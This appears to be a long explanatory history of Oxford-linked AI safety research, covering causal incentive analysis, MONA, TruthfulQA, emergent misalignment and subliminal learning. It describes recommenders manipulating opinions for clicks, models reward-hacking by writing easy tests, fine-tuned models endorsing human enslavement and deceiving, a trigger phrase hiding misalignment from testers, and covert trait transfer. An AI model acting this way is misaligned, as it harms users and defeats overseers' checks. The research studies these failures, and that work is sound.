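A university that uses a program to predict applicants' grades shows how the first two differ. In this example, an applicant's race affects which school they went to, and the school affects their grades at university. The program is given the school but not the race. Race has no value of information, because it affects grades only through the school, so adding it would not improve the predictions. It does have a response incentive, because the program uses the school, and an applicant of another race might have gone to a different one. If the university hides the school from the program,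 the predictions can no longer respond to race, but adding race would improve them.

Response incentives are sometimes a good thing. Designers want a system to respond to its shutdown button, for instance.

### The recommender that changes its users' opinions

Suppose a company wants an AI system to choose posts that a user will click on. The system has a model of the user's opinions, and the posts may change those opinions. In words, the diagram is

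original opinions → model of opinions → posts

original opinions → influenced opinions

posts → influenced opinions → clicks

posts → clicks

where the posts are the decision and the clicks are the utility. All three sets of opinions have value of control, because arrows lead from each of them to the clicks. The system would do better, for example, if its users had been easy to please from the start. But it can't change the opinions they arrived with. Of the three, only the influenced opinions lie on a path from the posts to the clicks, so they are the only ones with an instrumental control incentive.

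Suppose the system can show ten calm posts or ten angry ones, and the angry ones make the user angrier.

| Posts | Clicks if the user's opinions stay the same | Clicks if the user becomes angrier |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 5 | 2 |
| Angry | 4 | 8 |

Calm posts earn 5 clicks. Angry posts earn 8, so the system shows those. The formal definition of an instrumental control incentive compares the agent's usual expected utility with

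E[U, with X as it would have been after decision d]

while everything else stays as the best policy makes it. If the system shows angry posts but the user's opinions are as calm posts would have left them, it gets 4 clicks instead of 8. The two figures differ, so the incentive exists.

Everitt and colleagues remove the incentive by changing the objective. The company rewards the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts, based on the user's original opinions. The last two lines of the diagram become

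posts → influenced opinions

posts → predicted clicks ← model of opinions

and no path leads from the influenced opinions to the reward. Calm posts now score 5 and angry ones 4, so the system shows calm posts. It still has a reason to choose posts the user will like, because the path from posts to predicted clicks remains.

The test is a theorem. If the diagram has no path from the decision through X to the utility, no choice of numbers can create an instrumental control incentive on X. If there is such a path, whether the incentive exists depends on the numbers. For instance, it would disappear if angry users clicked exactly as often as everyone else. The test also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, so it gives the same result for a recommender that gains one click in a million by radicalising people and one that doubles its clicks that way.

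To use the theorem, the designer has to make two large assumptions: that the diagram is right, and that training produces an agent that maximises the utility in it. A missing arrow can make a dangerous system look safe, and somebody has to know the causes and effects before drawing the diagram, although Everitt and colleagues point out that many of them follow from the designer's own choices. The second assumption failed for the CoinRun agent, which earned its reward only from coins but learned to run to the right. A diagram with the coin as its utility would not have predicted that behaviour.

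### Ignoring one path on purpose

The recommender could still change people's opinions as a side effect, even with no reason to. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), Farquhar, Carey and Everitt generalised the remedy and tested how much this matters.

They call part of the world "delicate" if designers find it hard to say what they want for it and deliberate action could easily harm it. A person's political beliefs are one example. Their agent chooses the action a that maximises

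U(a, Z_ā)

where Z_ā is the delicate part of the world as it would have been after some default action ā. If calm posts are the default, this gives the same scores as before, 5 for calm posts and 4 for angry ones. The designers never have to decide which opinions people ought to have.

In the smallest experiment, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1 and the short path 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent judges every plan as though the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, it takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues say this is often what people want, because the agent adapts to events it did not plan. But the method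 only removes a motive for harm, and the agent walks past the person in the river because its objective includes no reward for helping.

Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grew more interested in whatever topics it showed them. Their method slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but did not stop it, and even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat. Removing the incentive to influence a delicate part of the world, such as users' preferences, is therefore enough for safety only if that part is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do much harm. They hypothesize that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and are exposed to many influences.

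When an agent acts over many steps, experiments alone can't measure the effect of one causal path, because nobody can both take an action and see how people would have changed without it. The designers therefore need a simulator or further assumptions.

The framework covers several older proposals, including one from 2020 by Armstrong and others for agents that learn their reward function while they act. That proposal bases the reward function on what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

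### Finding the agent in the diagram

To analyse an agent's incentives, researchers must first decide which part of a system is the agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm meets this definition because it will change its prices if it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe does not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

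Their main example is a mouse standing on ice between two squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. If it heads right, its chance of reaching the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it heads left, 0.30. If somebody moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the two figures swap, and a mouse that knows this will head left. An experimenter can therefore find the decision by changing how each part of the system works and watching which other parts adapt. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the right diagram under five assumptions, one of which is that agents always choose the best available policy.

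Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would behave the same way if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. But the thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if the heater cooled the room. Likewise, a policy that stops learning after training usually isn't an agent, while the training process that produced it is.

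The same paper found a fault in the recommender example. The safer recommender needs a model that predicts clicks from the user's original opinions. Everitt and colleagues had warned that this model must not include the effects of earlier posts, and suggested training it on posts shown one at a time. But companies commonly train such models on records of users who have already seen many posts. Such a model could predict 8 clicks for the angry posts, and the system would show them. The diagram is the same whichever way the model is trained, so both systems count as safe under the path test.

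Kenton and colleagues say this "casts doubt on the reliability of graphical incentive analysis". To fix it, they add nodes for the rules by which each variable depends on the others, so that an arrow can show the click model's rule changing when users react differently. They argue that the original test can be trusted if the agent's decision rule is the only one that depends on other rules in this way.

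They also answer an objection that Paul Christiano had raised privately in 2019. Some reinforcement learning systems have a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will earn, and an actor, which takes the action the critic rates highest. If a modeller treats only the critic as an agent, the diagram shows an incentive to predict accurately but none to influence the world, although the whole system plainly has one. The procedure finds two agents, and the path test was not designed for two. A simpler diagram that treats the whole system as one agent does show the incentive. Christiano was therefore right that a reasonable-looking diagram can easily mislead, and fixing the problem requires experiments on the system as well as a diagram of it.

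### How strongly a system pursues a goal

An experiment can show that a system adapts without showing how strongly it pursues a particular goal. In 2024 Matt MacDermott, Everitt and others proposed a measure based on prediction. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it is trying, imperfectly, to maximise a given utility function than by guessing at random. The model of imperfect choice is the noisy rationality used to infer people's preferences. Suppose a mouse heads for the more promising square nine times in ten. An observer who knows this does better than a coin toss by

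0.9 log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

per choice. A perfectly reliable mouse would score 1 bit, and one that wandered at random would score 0.

Everitt and another group of colleagues took a more practical approach to language models in 2025. They gave models tasks made up of smaller parts, such as measuring blocks and then building a tower from the best ones. They tested each model on the parts separately and compared its performance on the whole task with what those abilities should have allowed. Most models fell short, and prompts urging them to try harder had only a moderate effect. The models date from early 2025, so the result may not hold for agents sold in 2026. It suggests that a model can fail a task for lack of persistence rather than ability, so a test of its abilities may underestimate what a more persistent successor could do.

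Other members of the Causal Incentives Working Group studied intention. According to the group's list of papers, *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention in causal models and connects it with a behavioural test that researchers can apply to language models.

### What a capable agent must know about the world

A designer has to know how the world works to draw a causal influence diagram. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that the agent itself must have learned a causal model of its environment if it can adapt to a large enough range of changes in that environment.

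The proof shows how an observer could recover the model from the agent's choices. For a simplified example, suppose a council's AI system decides whether to send out gritting lorries, which is worth doing when the chance of ice is above one half. The observer tells it that somebody will ice the road deliberately with probability q, and that otherwise the weather will decide. If the system thinks the natural chance of ice is p, it sends the lorries when

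q + (1 − q) × p > 0.5

If it starts sending them when q reaches 0.375, then p must be 0.2. The observer can repeat the test after changing the temperature of the road, and again after changing only the reading on a thermometer. A system that distinguishes the two will change its estimate of ice only in the first case, so the observer can tell from its choices that it treats the temperature as a cause of ice and the reading only as a sign.

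For an agent that always chooses perfectly, this recovers the causal model exactly in almost all cases. If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible result, the error in the recovered model is roughly proportional to the shortfall. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a good enough causal model is sufficient for adapting well.

These theorems assume that the agent's decision does not change the part of the environment that determines its utility. That fits a system that labels images, but it excludes a robot that moves things around. *General agents contain world models* (2025) extends the idea to agents that pursue goals over many steps. It calls an agent competent if, for every goal of up to a certain length,

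P(agent reaches the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent reaches it)

where δ is a small rate of failure. The observer this time offers the agent a choice of goals. For example, a robot is going to try a stiff door 100 times, and can aim either for the door to open at most r times or for it to open more than r times. If it switches from the second goal to the first when r passes 70, it evidently expects the door to open about 70 per cent of the time. An agent that cares only about its next step is an exception, because it can choose perfectly without knowing these probabilities.

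*World Models in Pieces* (2026) points out that a real agent is usually much better at some tasks than at others, and that a guarantee about its average skill doesn't show which parts of its model are accurate. A household robot might understand doors well and stairs badly. The paper therefore tests the agent on short goals built around one transition, such as a single attempt to open a door, and derives a limit on how wrong the agent's model of that transition can be.

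These theorems assume that the observer already knows the agent's goal and can therefore infer its beliefs from its choices. They don't conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, which is that an observer can't infer what a person wants from their behaviour.

Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024), discusses how the 2024 theorem could help with safety. If capable agents contain causal models, designers might be able to use those models to work out and change the agents' incentives. Carey is cautious for two reasons. Real systems don't adapt to every possible change, so they need not have complete causal models. And whatever causal model a system does have may be spread across millions of numbers inside a neural network, where designers can't easily read or alter it.

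### A group spread across several employers

The research had roots at both DeepMind and FHI. In his thesis, Carey recalls talking with Everitt at FHI in 2019 about how the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal models might apply to AI safety. In an early paper from 2019, Everitt and colleagues treated an agent as having an incentive to influence any variable it would gain from manipulating. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) points out that this definition wrongly includes variables the agent cannot change, such as the opinions users already hold when they arrive. The concept of an instrumental control incentive corrected this flaw.

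The two of them founded the Causal Incentives Working Group. A notice from the Future of Humanity Institute dates this to late 2020, while Carey's CV gives 2021. Either way, the group started around the time of the freeze. Its members already had employers or university places elsewhere, so it did not depend on FHI for new posts.

Carey became a research fellow at FHI in November 2018 and led its AI safety team from 2019. In 2020 he began a doctorate in statistics at Oxford, funded by Open Philanthropy. He left FHI in July 2022, interned at DeepMind for the next three months, and finished his thesis in June 2024, two months after the closure. His fellowship lasted more than three and a half years, longer than FHI's usual first contract, so his departure is not much evidence about the freeze.

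*Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) listed thirteen members of the group in July 2023. Five were at Oxford, two at Google DeepMind, and the others at universities in London, New York and Barcelona. In May 2024, three weeks after FHI closed, Everitt presented the world-model theorems using slides by Richens and himself that still listed four members at Oxford, including Carey and Lewis Hammond. The group had lost its original Oxford home, but its work continued directly, with most of its Oxford members still in the group and Everitt at Google DeepMind.

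### From diagrams to training

MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) is probably the closest this research has come to the training of language models. Sebastian Farquhar, who led the work on path-specific objectives, proposed it with colleagues at Google DeepMind in 2025. It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacks, including ones that people would not recognise.

In one MONA experiment, a language model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the model if the program passes, so it learns to write tests that are easy to pass. In the causal diagram, a path runs from the tests through the program's result to the reward. MONA trains each step only on that step's immediate reward. To keep the system useful at long tasks, that reward includes an overseer's judgement of whether the step is likely to help later. The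 model then gains nothing from writing easy tests unless the overseer approves of them.

The model can still gain through the overseer, by writing tests that look better than they are. Using MONA also means giving up good plans that the overseer can't recognise as good. It is therefore most attractive where people can judge a single step fairly well but would have trouble following a long plan.

Carey and Everitt also applied their diagrams to shutdown. In the games they studied, an AI system will not harm its overseer if it obeys the instruction to stop and is cautious about what happens afterward, and if the overseer is vigilant enough to give the instruction when it is needed. How to keep the overseer vigilant remains an open question. Carey thinks researchers should more often start from a safety problem and use incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing the concepts first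 and then looking for a use.

He acknowledged in 2024 that only a handful of projects had tried the concepts in practical experiments. As of October 2026, there is no public sign that a developer has used a causal influence diagram or a path-specific objective to decide how to train a deployed system, and the published evidence for MONA comes from experiments. Carey says this is because designers would need to know either how a system manipulates people or how those people would have changed without it. Most leading AI systems don't use explicit causal models, and data about users can be expensive to collect. The change might also reduce a system's performance. In the example with calm and angry posts, the safer recommender gets 5 clicks while the other gets 8.

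## From learning preferences to testing truthfulness: Owain Evans's group

Before they worked on causal diagrams, Ryan Carey and Zachary Kenton helped Owain Evans with an FHI project on predicting people's judgements. Evans came to Oxford after a doctorate at MIT on inferring preferences from behaviour, and he worked on related questions for several years. From 2021 he instead tested whether language models gave true answers, and later he tested them for unintended things they had learned in training. He now runs a non-profit in Berkeley, California.

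### Alice and the doughnut shop

Most methods for inferring what people want treat their mistakes as random slips. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled two kinds of mistake that are not random: false beliefs, and plans that people make and then abandon. For the second kind they used hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward worth U that is d steps away counts for only

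U / (1 + kd)

where k measures impatience. This describes someone who takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30.

In their main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 10 and the cafe is worth 18. The shop is four steps away and the cafe six. At the start the doughnut counts for 10/5, or 2, and the cafe for 18/7, or about 2.6, so she heads for the cafe. At the shop door the doughnut counts for 10 and the cafe, still two steps away, for 6. Beth has the same preferences but knows she would give in at the door, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

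Evans and colleagues wrote a program that considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs and impatience. It calculates how probable each combination would make Alice's observed walk, and favours the combinations that explain the walk well. A program that only counted meals would infer that Alice likes doughnuts best.

In one test, a person ate doughnuts on two walks and took the long way to the cafe on a third. The program gave a 59 per cent probability that this person preferred the cafe, whereas a version that did not account for impatience inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54 per cent (plus or minus 7 points) chose the cafe, which is compatible with an even split. The program's result and the people's answers were therefore similar mainly because neither showed a clear preference.

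The program could find only the kinds of mistake its authors had written into it. Two years later, Armstrong and Mindermann proved that every method of this sort needs some assumption about the kinds of mistake people make.

### Blocking an agent's worst mistakes

An agent that learns by trial and error normally has to make a mistake before it learns to avoid it, which is unacceptable if the mistake is hitting a pedestrian. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues therefore put a person between the agent and its environment. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. A neural network called the blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over the job. The agent was supposed to learn from these interventions, whereas Orseau and Armstrong had wanted an agent to learn nothing from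 interruptions.

The experiments used three Atari games with invented catastrophes. In Pong the agent had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders it had to avoid shooting its own defences, and in Road Runner it had to avoid dying on the first level. Saunders and Sastry watched each frame for the first four and a half hours, and the blocker supervised the next 12 to 24 hours. Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Agents with oversight caused none in Pong or Space Invaders, and in Road Runner the catastrophe rate fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

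Other agents got a large penalty for each catastrophe, but nothing prevented them from causing one, and they never stopped entirely. In Pong, this was because the network gradually forgot how bad the forbidden zone was and had to enter it again to relearn. The blocker therefore has to stay in place permanently.

The Pong blocker worked even against an agent that earlier training had rewarded for entering the zone. The Road Runner blocker was less reliable, because the agent found situations that the blocker misclassified. The method also takes a lot of human time when catastrophes are rare. If a blocker needs 1,000 examples and the agent attempts one catastrophe in every 10,000 frames, a person watching ten frames a second needs about 278 hours to collect them. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their version would take years of human time in some other Atari games.

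### Judgements that take time

People often change their minds when they think a question through. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) wanted a program to predict the answer people reach after careful thought. They were interested partly because of alignment, since an AI that imitates human decisions is promising only if it imitates careful ones. But careful judgements take a long time to collect. Checking a lecture for errors might take five hours, while forming a first impression takes half a minute. They planned to collect many quick judgements and fewer slow ones, so that a program could learn when quick judgements predict slow ones.

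More than 800 people gave about 25,000 judgements. Some were estimates involving quantities, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, and others were about whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true. For the estimates, people gave a probability within 15 seconds and could revise it in the next minute, then again in the three minutes after that. For the political statements, they had more time and could do some online research.

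The project measured each program by the average squared difference between its prediction and the person's slow judgement. On the estimates, always predicting 50 per cent gave an error of 0.138, and the best program reduced this to 0.098. On the political statements, the error fell only from 0.137 to 0.123. The best program simply pooled people's answers to the same question, ignoring the question's wording and who was answering.

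Evans and colleagues said the dataset had serious problems. Extra time changed people's answers less than expected, and differences between people were hard to tell from noise. Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for a program to learn much from their wording. The app that collected the data has been discontinued, according to the *Predicting Slow Judgments* project page from Ought, the non-profit lab that ran the study with FHI.

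One suggested improvement was a language model that could judge the statements itself, but the models available in 2018 were not good enough. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could at least attempt an answer to almost any question, so it became worth asking how often its answers were true.

### Truthful systems and honest systems

Suppose an AI system that sells used cars tells a customer that a car has never been in an accident. The system is truthful if its statements are true, and honest if it believes them. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) argued that regulators and developers should aim first for truthfulness. Inspectors can check a car's history without deciding what it means for an AI to believe something. Also, if inspectors check only for honesty and false statements sell cars, the pressure to sell may produce a system that passes because it believes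 damaged cars are sound. Evans and colleagues call this strategic delusion.

No system can be right every time, so their proposed standard is to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. The standard could rise as the systems improve. One kind of institution would certify systems before release, and another would rule on challenged statements.

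They gave several reasons for holding AI to a stricter standard than people. Laws against lying often depend on an intention to deceive, which is hard to attribute to a program, and nobody can hold a program personally liable like an employee. One system could also tell personalised lies to millions of customers. Strict standards may also have fewer drawbacks for AI, since developers can monitor an AI's statements more thoroughly than an employer can monitor employees' conversations, and people may care less about protecting an AI's right to lie.

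Somebody has to decide what is true, and Evans and colleagues worried that political interests might capture the institutions that do this and use them for censorship or propaganda. They wanted rules that prohibited only egregious falsehoods, left AI systems free to suggest unorthodox views, and did not tie judges too closely to earlier rulings. Such rules would work reasonably well for claims about a car's accident record, but would help less with political claims, where a fact-checker can choose which statements to examine and how literally to read them.

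Six of the eight authors listed FHI as an affiliation, although Cotton-Barratt had resigned two months before the paper appeared. William Saunders, who had built the blocker at Oxford, was at OpenAI by then.

### The TruthfulQA questions

A language model can give a false answer because it has learned too little, as when GPT-3 got 1,241 × 123 wrong. More training should reduce errors of that kind. A model can also give a false answer because it has learned its training text very well. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call these answers imitative falsehoods in *TruthfulQA*. If people often write that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, a model that predicts what people write will tend to repeat it.

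Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. They tested an early batch on the largest GPT-3 model and threw away the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false. A model could therefore get a perfect score for truthfulness by replying "No comment" every time, so they also recorded whether each answer was informative.

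| Kind of answer | Best model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| True | 58% | 94% |
| True and informative | 21% | 87% |
| False and informative | 42% | 6% |

The comparison slightly favoured the human. One person set the human score by answering 250 questions with access to the internet, while the models could use only what they had learned. Lin and colleagues had also chosen about half the questions because GPT-3 did badly on them. Two outside checkers disagreed with 6 to 7 per cent of the reference answers, far too few to explain the gap.

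Larger models were generally less truthful. In one family, the largest was 17 per cent less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version explained what a mirror is, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Larger models did better on questions that had the same sentence structure but did not touch on popular misconceptions. This supports the explanation that they had learned the misconceptions, rather than that the original questions were confusing in some other way that affected larger models more.

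These scores are for models from 2021 or earlier, which mostly just imitated text. Lin and colleagues expected that training with goals other than imitation would help more than making models larger, and developers soon did such training on a large scale, using human feedback. Newer models in an appendix already scored higher, though still well below the person.

Developers adopted the benchmark widely, and Ough reported in 2024 that major developers still used it. It is now a weak test of the best models. The questions and answers have been public for years, so a model may have seen them in training and could therefore score well without being as truthful on new questions. Some multiple-choice versions also let a model guess the right option from the wording of the others, and Evans and colleagues released a new version in 2025 to fix this.

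### From Oxford to Berkeley

Evans was based in Berkeley from 2022, but it is unclear when his Oxford post ended. He gave a talk on truthful language models on 15 February 2023, according to the University of Toronto's *SRI Seminar Series* (2023), and a University of Toronto biography for a talk on the same work still called him a research associate at FHI. He may have kept the title after he stopped working there.

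That April, Evans received money to research a new subject: whether AI models have situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what they are and of their circumstances. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — Situational Awareness Research* lists three grants for this work, totalling $408,971. Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest donor, had recommended them. It then recommended a grant to start a research group under Evans. Open Philanthropy first listed the amount as $838,620, but by July 2025 it had grown to $1,652,076, according to Good Ventures.

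The group took the name Truthful AI, after the 2021 paper. Its funders described its purpose as finding out whether AI models have dangerous capabilities, a different aim from setting standards for true statements. According to *Truthful AI*, a MATS page for applicants to a research training programme, the group is an independent non-profit that works from a shared office in Berkeley.

Evans's team at Truthful AI was new. On his list of researchers he has mentored, the only two now working there, James Chua and Jan Betley, began working with him in 2024. People from his Oxford years went elsewhere. Stephanie Lin joined OpenAI, Lukas Finnveden joined Redwood Research, Saunders eventually moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Kenton went to Google DeepMind. Some collaborators from those years still worked with him. Jacob Hilton, who had worked on TruthfulQA from OpenAI, co-wrote the group's 2025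 paper on subliminal learning, and Sören Mindermann, formerly of FHI, helped with a lie detector in 2023.

The lie detector asks a model a fixed set of questions unrelated to the suspected lie and predicts from the answers whether the model was lying. In 2021 Evans had preferred truthfulness to honesty partly because it avoided the question of what an AI believes. Lie detection raises that question again, because a false statement is a lie in the ordinary sense only if the speaker has some idea of the truth.

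### Facts learned in one direction

In 2023 Lukas Berglund, Evans and others reported a failure they called the reversal curse. A model trained on text saying that Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany may be unable to say who the ninth Chancellor was. The researchers trained models on invented facts, such as the name of a fictitious composer, so that no earlier training text could have stated them in the reverse order. The models could usually complete a fact in the order they had learned it, but almost never in reverse.

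They also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parent's name, it could name the child only 33 per cent of the time. Websites mention Tom Cruise far more often than they mention his mother, and mostly introduce her as his mother, so the model had mainly seen the fact stated in one direction.

Training on "A is B" makes B more likely after A, but nothing in the procedure directly makes A more likely after B. The models could reverse a fact given in the prompt, so they had trouble recalling facts rather than reasoning about them. A wrong answer on a test like TruthfulQA therefore does not prove that a model lacks the information.

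In other experiments, the group found that models can infer facts that no single training example contains. A model trained only on the results of individual coin flips could report whether the coin was biased. The group also wrote more than 12,000 questions in seven categories to measure models' situational awareness. Both projects, like the group's best-known result, concern what a model learns from training beyond the text itself.

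### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025 Betley, Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI's relations with people. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code, as expected, but in unrelated conversations it also said that AI should enslave humans, gave harmful advice and acted deceptively.

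They measured this with eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and changed the training data to find out what had caused it:

| Further training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| Insecure code, which the user did not ask for | About 20% |
| Secure code | Almost none |
| Insecure code, which the user requested for a security course | Almost none |

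The last row matters most because the code has the same flaws and only the request differs, giving the assistant an innocent reason to write them. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the change. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would harm a user without saying so.

The researchers had selected questions that brought the behaviour out, so the 20 per cent figure is not a rate for ordinary conversation. The effect was weaker in some other models. In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt included a particular phrase. The model then gave misaligned answers only when the prompt included that phrase, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have thought the model safe.

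Like the agent that ran past the coin, these models had training data that fitted more than one lesson, including a narrow one, to put flaws in code, and a broad one, to harm the user. Researchers at OpenAI examined GPT-4o's internal activity and found a pattern associated with morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening the pattern made the model behave worse, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. The researchers could also reverse most of the misalignment by training on a few hundred good examples. This suggests that the models could already imitate such a character and that training on insecure code made them more likely to do so. Armstrong and Gorman's idea of lowered inhibitions fits the security-course result less well, unless the stated purpose was enough to keep the inhibitions in place.

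The group continued to test how little it takes to make a model misaligned. Evans lists a later study in which models that learned to cheat the scoring on harmless tasks became misaligned more generally. Another found the effect in models that reason step by step before they answer. In January 2026 *Nature* published the original work, including results from newer models that gave misaligned answers in up to half of cases.

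### Preferences hidden in numbers

In the 2025 experiments on subliminal learning, researchers told one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain list and trained a second copy, the student, on what remained. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards, though the word "owl" never appeared in the data.

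Harmful traits were passed on in the same way. When the teacher was a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, students trained on its numbers sometimes gave misaligned answers too, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

The transfer generally failed when the teacher and student came from different base models, so the numbers probably do not contain a code that any reader could learn. A simplified version of the group's mathematical argument shows why a shared starting point matters. Let d be the small change to the network's internal numbers that turned the original model into the teacher. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original's by about Jd, where J records how each output responds to each internal number. If the student starts from the original model and takes one small training step towards the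 teacher's outputs, its own internal numbers change by

ηJᵀJd

where η is the size of the step. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply this change by d:

d · ηJᵀJd = η|Jd|²

A square cannot be negative, so the student either moves towards the teacher or does not move in that direction at all. This holds whatever the outputs are about. The argument does not apply to a student with a different starting network, because its J is different.

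The argument covers a single small training step, but the experiments suggest that the effect persists over the many steps of real training. This matters because developers often train one model on text written by another. They can screen that text for bad content and still pass on a trait that no reader would find in it. Checking where the text came from and which model the student started as gives some additional protection.

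### What became of the first question

In his later work, Evans still runs small experiments with colleagues, adds a comparison for each rival explanation and reports what went wrong. Honesty has been a recurring interest since 2021, and the 2018 work on political statements was a modest forerunner. But none of the papers Evans lists from after 2021 is about his original question of how an AI could work out what a person wants.

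In both periods, behaviour alone left several explanations open. When Alice eats a doughnut, an observer has to decide whether this shows a preference or a moment of weakness. When a model writes insecure code, its developers have to decide whether it is helping with a class or harming a user. But the purpose has changed from learning a person's goals to finding out what goals a machine has picked up.

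Other researchers developed the Oxford work on human intervention further, mainly in robotics. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) cites *Trial without Error*. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned system decides when to interrupt a robot, chooses the correction and hands back control, while a person remains as a backup. This system is similar to the 2017 blocker, but it keeps learning alongside the robot, which could help with the situations that fooled the Road Runner blocker. The similarity alone does not show that the idea came from Oxford.

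Researchers elsewhere also worked on preferences and biases, including at Berkeley, where some tried to learn a person's biases from data. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) shows that preferences can be easier to infer when people make decisions under uncertainty. Suppose a doctor treats patients whenever their chance of being ill exceeds 20 per cent, because she thinks a missed illness is four times as bad as a needless treatment. If many of her patients are doubtful cases, an observer can find the threshold from her decisions and work out that ratio, which would be impossible if all of them were obviously ill or obviously well. The paper shows that this can work even when the person does not decide optimally.

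This is a much smaller problem than the one Evans took on in 2015, because the observer has to learn only how one person weighs two kinds of error. Language-model developers mostly kept the assumption he had set out to replace, because the usual formula for reward models treats people's mistakes as random.

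## Digital minds: from an Oxford programme to AI welfare organisations

FHI's work on digital minds concerned what people might do to AI systems and whether it would matter for the systems' own sake, whereas alignment research concerns what AI systems might do to people. These questions are different because a system could do exactly what its owners want and be miserable, or be very dangerous and feel nothing. The questions still affect each other. For example, Armstrong's precautions for an oracle included resetting it after every run, which is harmless if the oracle is a tool but perhaps not if it is a moral patient.

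According to Sandberg, digital minds had long interested FHI and became an increasing focus in its last few years. In 2006 Bostrom published a paper on what happens to an experience when computers run the same computation more than once. A year later FHI held a workshop on whole brain emulation, which would copy the working structure of a brain into software, and Sandberg later wrote about the ethics of doing so. By 2020 Bostrom and Carl Shulman were asking how people could share a society with very large numbers of digital minds.

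### Minds that gain more from the same resources

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being, by imagining "utility monsters" that gain so much from other people's sacrifices that a utilitarian would have to give them everything. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020, published as a book chapter in 2021), Shulman and Bostrom argued that digital minds could be real utility monsters. They call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a super-beneficiary. A super-patient has a higher moral status than a human, so its interests count for more even when they are no stronger. Some philosophers deny that any being could have a higher moral status than a human, so the argument relies mostly on super-beneficiaries.

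Suppose the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. The same energy could then provide either one month of human life or 120 months of digital life. If a month of life is worth about as much to a digital mind as to a person, the digital minds have a much stronger claim to energy when it is scarce.

With enough hardware, a digital mind could also think thousands of times faster than a person and fit thousands of subjective years into a calendar year. It might feel more pleasure, too. Shulman and Bostrom suspect that evolution gave people stronger pains than pleasures because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters that much. A designer would not have to copy this imbalance. And if well-being means getting what one wants, a designer could give a mind desires that are easy to satisfy, such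 as wanting there to be at least fourteen stars. Some philosophers would refuse to count such an odd desire, but a designer could also choose ordinary ones, such as desires for friendship and knowledge, and satisfy them in virtual reality with few resources.

Shulman and Bostrom list nine such paths and argue that at least one will probably work. Their argument is less robust than it sounds, because all nine fail if digital minds cannot be moral patients.

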